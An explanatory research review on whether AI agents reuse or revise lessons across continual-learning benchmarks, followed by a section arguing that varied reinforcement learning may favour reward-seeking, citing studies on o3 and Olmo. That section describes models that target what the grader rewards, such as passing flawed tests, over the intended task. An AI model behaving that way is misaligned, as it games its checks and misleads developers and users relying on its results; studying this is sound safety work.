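In *AgentCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues control the order of tasks to test whether agents reuse what they have learned, rather than whether they give up a lesson that no longer holds. They build some sequences so that partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks are useful later, and compare them with sequences where this isn't guaranteed. Differences between types of memory were clearer in the controlled sequences. In the others, the gains from memory were often small, and memory sometimes made agents worse.

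### Do agents revise their lessons?

In Asawa and colleagues' tests, agents often held on to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. The largest gain, 25.4%, came from keeping the full history in Claude Sonnet 4.6's context. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept its own summary notes. The tests used models from early 2026, and newer ones may revise their beliefs more readily.

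The notes hurt results most in poker. The agent played 120 hands against opponents with fixed strategies, and the opponents were replaced several times. Bluffing was useless against one opponent, which never folded, but worked against another that folded too often. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the unit of the bets) when it played each hand without memory, 340 with the full history and only 115 with its notes. Outdated lessons about earlier opponents could explain this, but so could poor notes in general, and the experiment didn't test which was responsible.

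Agents can also revise their estimates too quickly. In the sales task, an agent has to infer constant growth rates from a changing selection of data. One agent reacted to its latest errors instead of looking for the stable rate. It first decided it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York and forecast about 230 a year for the next five years. After the next round, it decided it had underestimated them and forecast a rise from 321 to 580.

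To separate these problems, Asawa and colleagues split the gain into two parts. The first is the gain on the first task after each change of conditions, which reflects what the agent carries over. The second is the gain on the remaining tasks, where the agent can adapt to the new conditions. A negative first part would suggest that the agent misapplied old lessons. This measure is noisy for the database task because only one question per run immediately follows a change.

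In the Cohort Studies task, an agent estimates survival rates for a fictional disease from five studies with differently biased samples. Agents learned almost nothing from one study to the next, and Asawa and colleagues write that the agents appeared "misled by spurious correlations". But the experiment didn't isolate any cue, and the agents received no scores that could have revealed their errors. In one example, the agent had useful evidence from earlier studies but decided that it didn't apply, which is a failure to use memory rather than a shortcut.

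The sales task would suit a proper test because it includes columns, such as a weather index, that look useful but have no causal effect, and these columns change during the sequence. Asawa and colleagues report only overall accuracy, but a researcher could alter one column and measure how much the forecasts change.

These benchmarks resemble a stream more than the experiments with search cues or robot arms do, because agents keep learning as tasks arrive. But the sequences in Continual Learning Bench have only 12 to 120 tasks, and the designers decide what changes and when. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) mentions an even closer match, FutureSim, where agents forecast world events from news presented in its original order.

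Failing to update can also hurt an agent's performance when conditions change. *Adaptive Auto-Harness* (2026) compared agents whose harness (the instructions, tools and stored knowledge around the model) stayed frozen with agents that kept updating it. The frozen agents fell further behind as the new tasks became less like the old ones, with a correlation of −0.53. This supports continued learning but doesn't show whether the frozen agents fell behind because of misleading cues or because they lacked knowledge about the new tasks.

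### Why variety may favour reward-seeking

Varied data helped the robots because following the instruction worked from both cameras, while following the camera didn't. But variety favours any strategy that works everywhere, even an unintended one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some model traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is *reward-seeking*, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and does that. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model. Even if reward-seeking is rare at the start, enough variety can make it dominant.

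A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a narrow shortcut works in one of K training environments and a general strategy works in all of them. Each environment gets an equal share of T updates, and each update raises the log-odds of the strategies that work there by c. In its own environment, the shortcut gains as much as the general strategy, but the general strategy also gains from all the others. Its lead therefore grows by

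cT(1 − 1/K)

If the general strategy starts out 1,000 times less likely, it must gain ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to catch up. With cT = 8, it falls short in four environments, where it gains 6.0, but catches up in eight, where it gains 7.0.

Doing tasks as intended and seeking reward are both general strategies, so training on varied tasks doesn't by itself favour either one. They earn the same if the grader rewards exactly the intended behaviour, but reward-seeking earns more when the grader makes mistakes. For example, if automatic tests wrongly reject a correct program, an agent that tries to write a correct program gets nothing, while one that tries to satisfy the tests can still succeed. Unusual levels exposed the wrong goal in the mazes used to study goal misgeneralization, but cases like this one reward the wrong goal, so adding more of them would make the problem worse. Developers would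 have to correct the grader or find another source of feedback.

This shortcut would also be hard to detect in training, because a reward-seeking model scores at least as well as an honest one. It becomes detectable when the model believes that the grader wants something other than what users or developers want. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for it this way in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning, taught each one that the grader and another party had conflicting wishes, and found that later versions sided more with the grader.

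vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, including their training, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it does mean that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a measurable shift. Neither study varied the number of environments while keeping the amount of training the same, which would be the direct test of whether variety favours reward-seeking.
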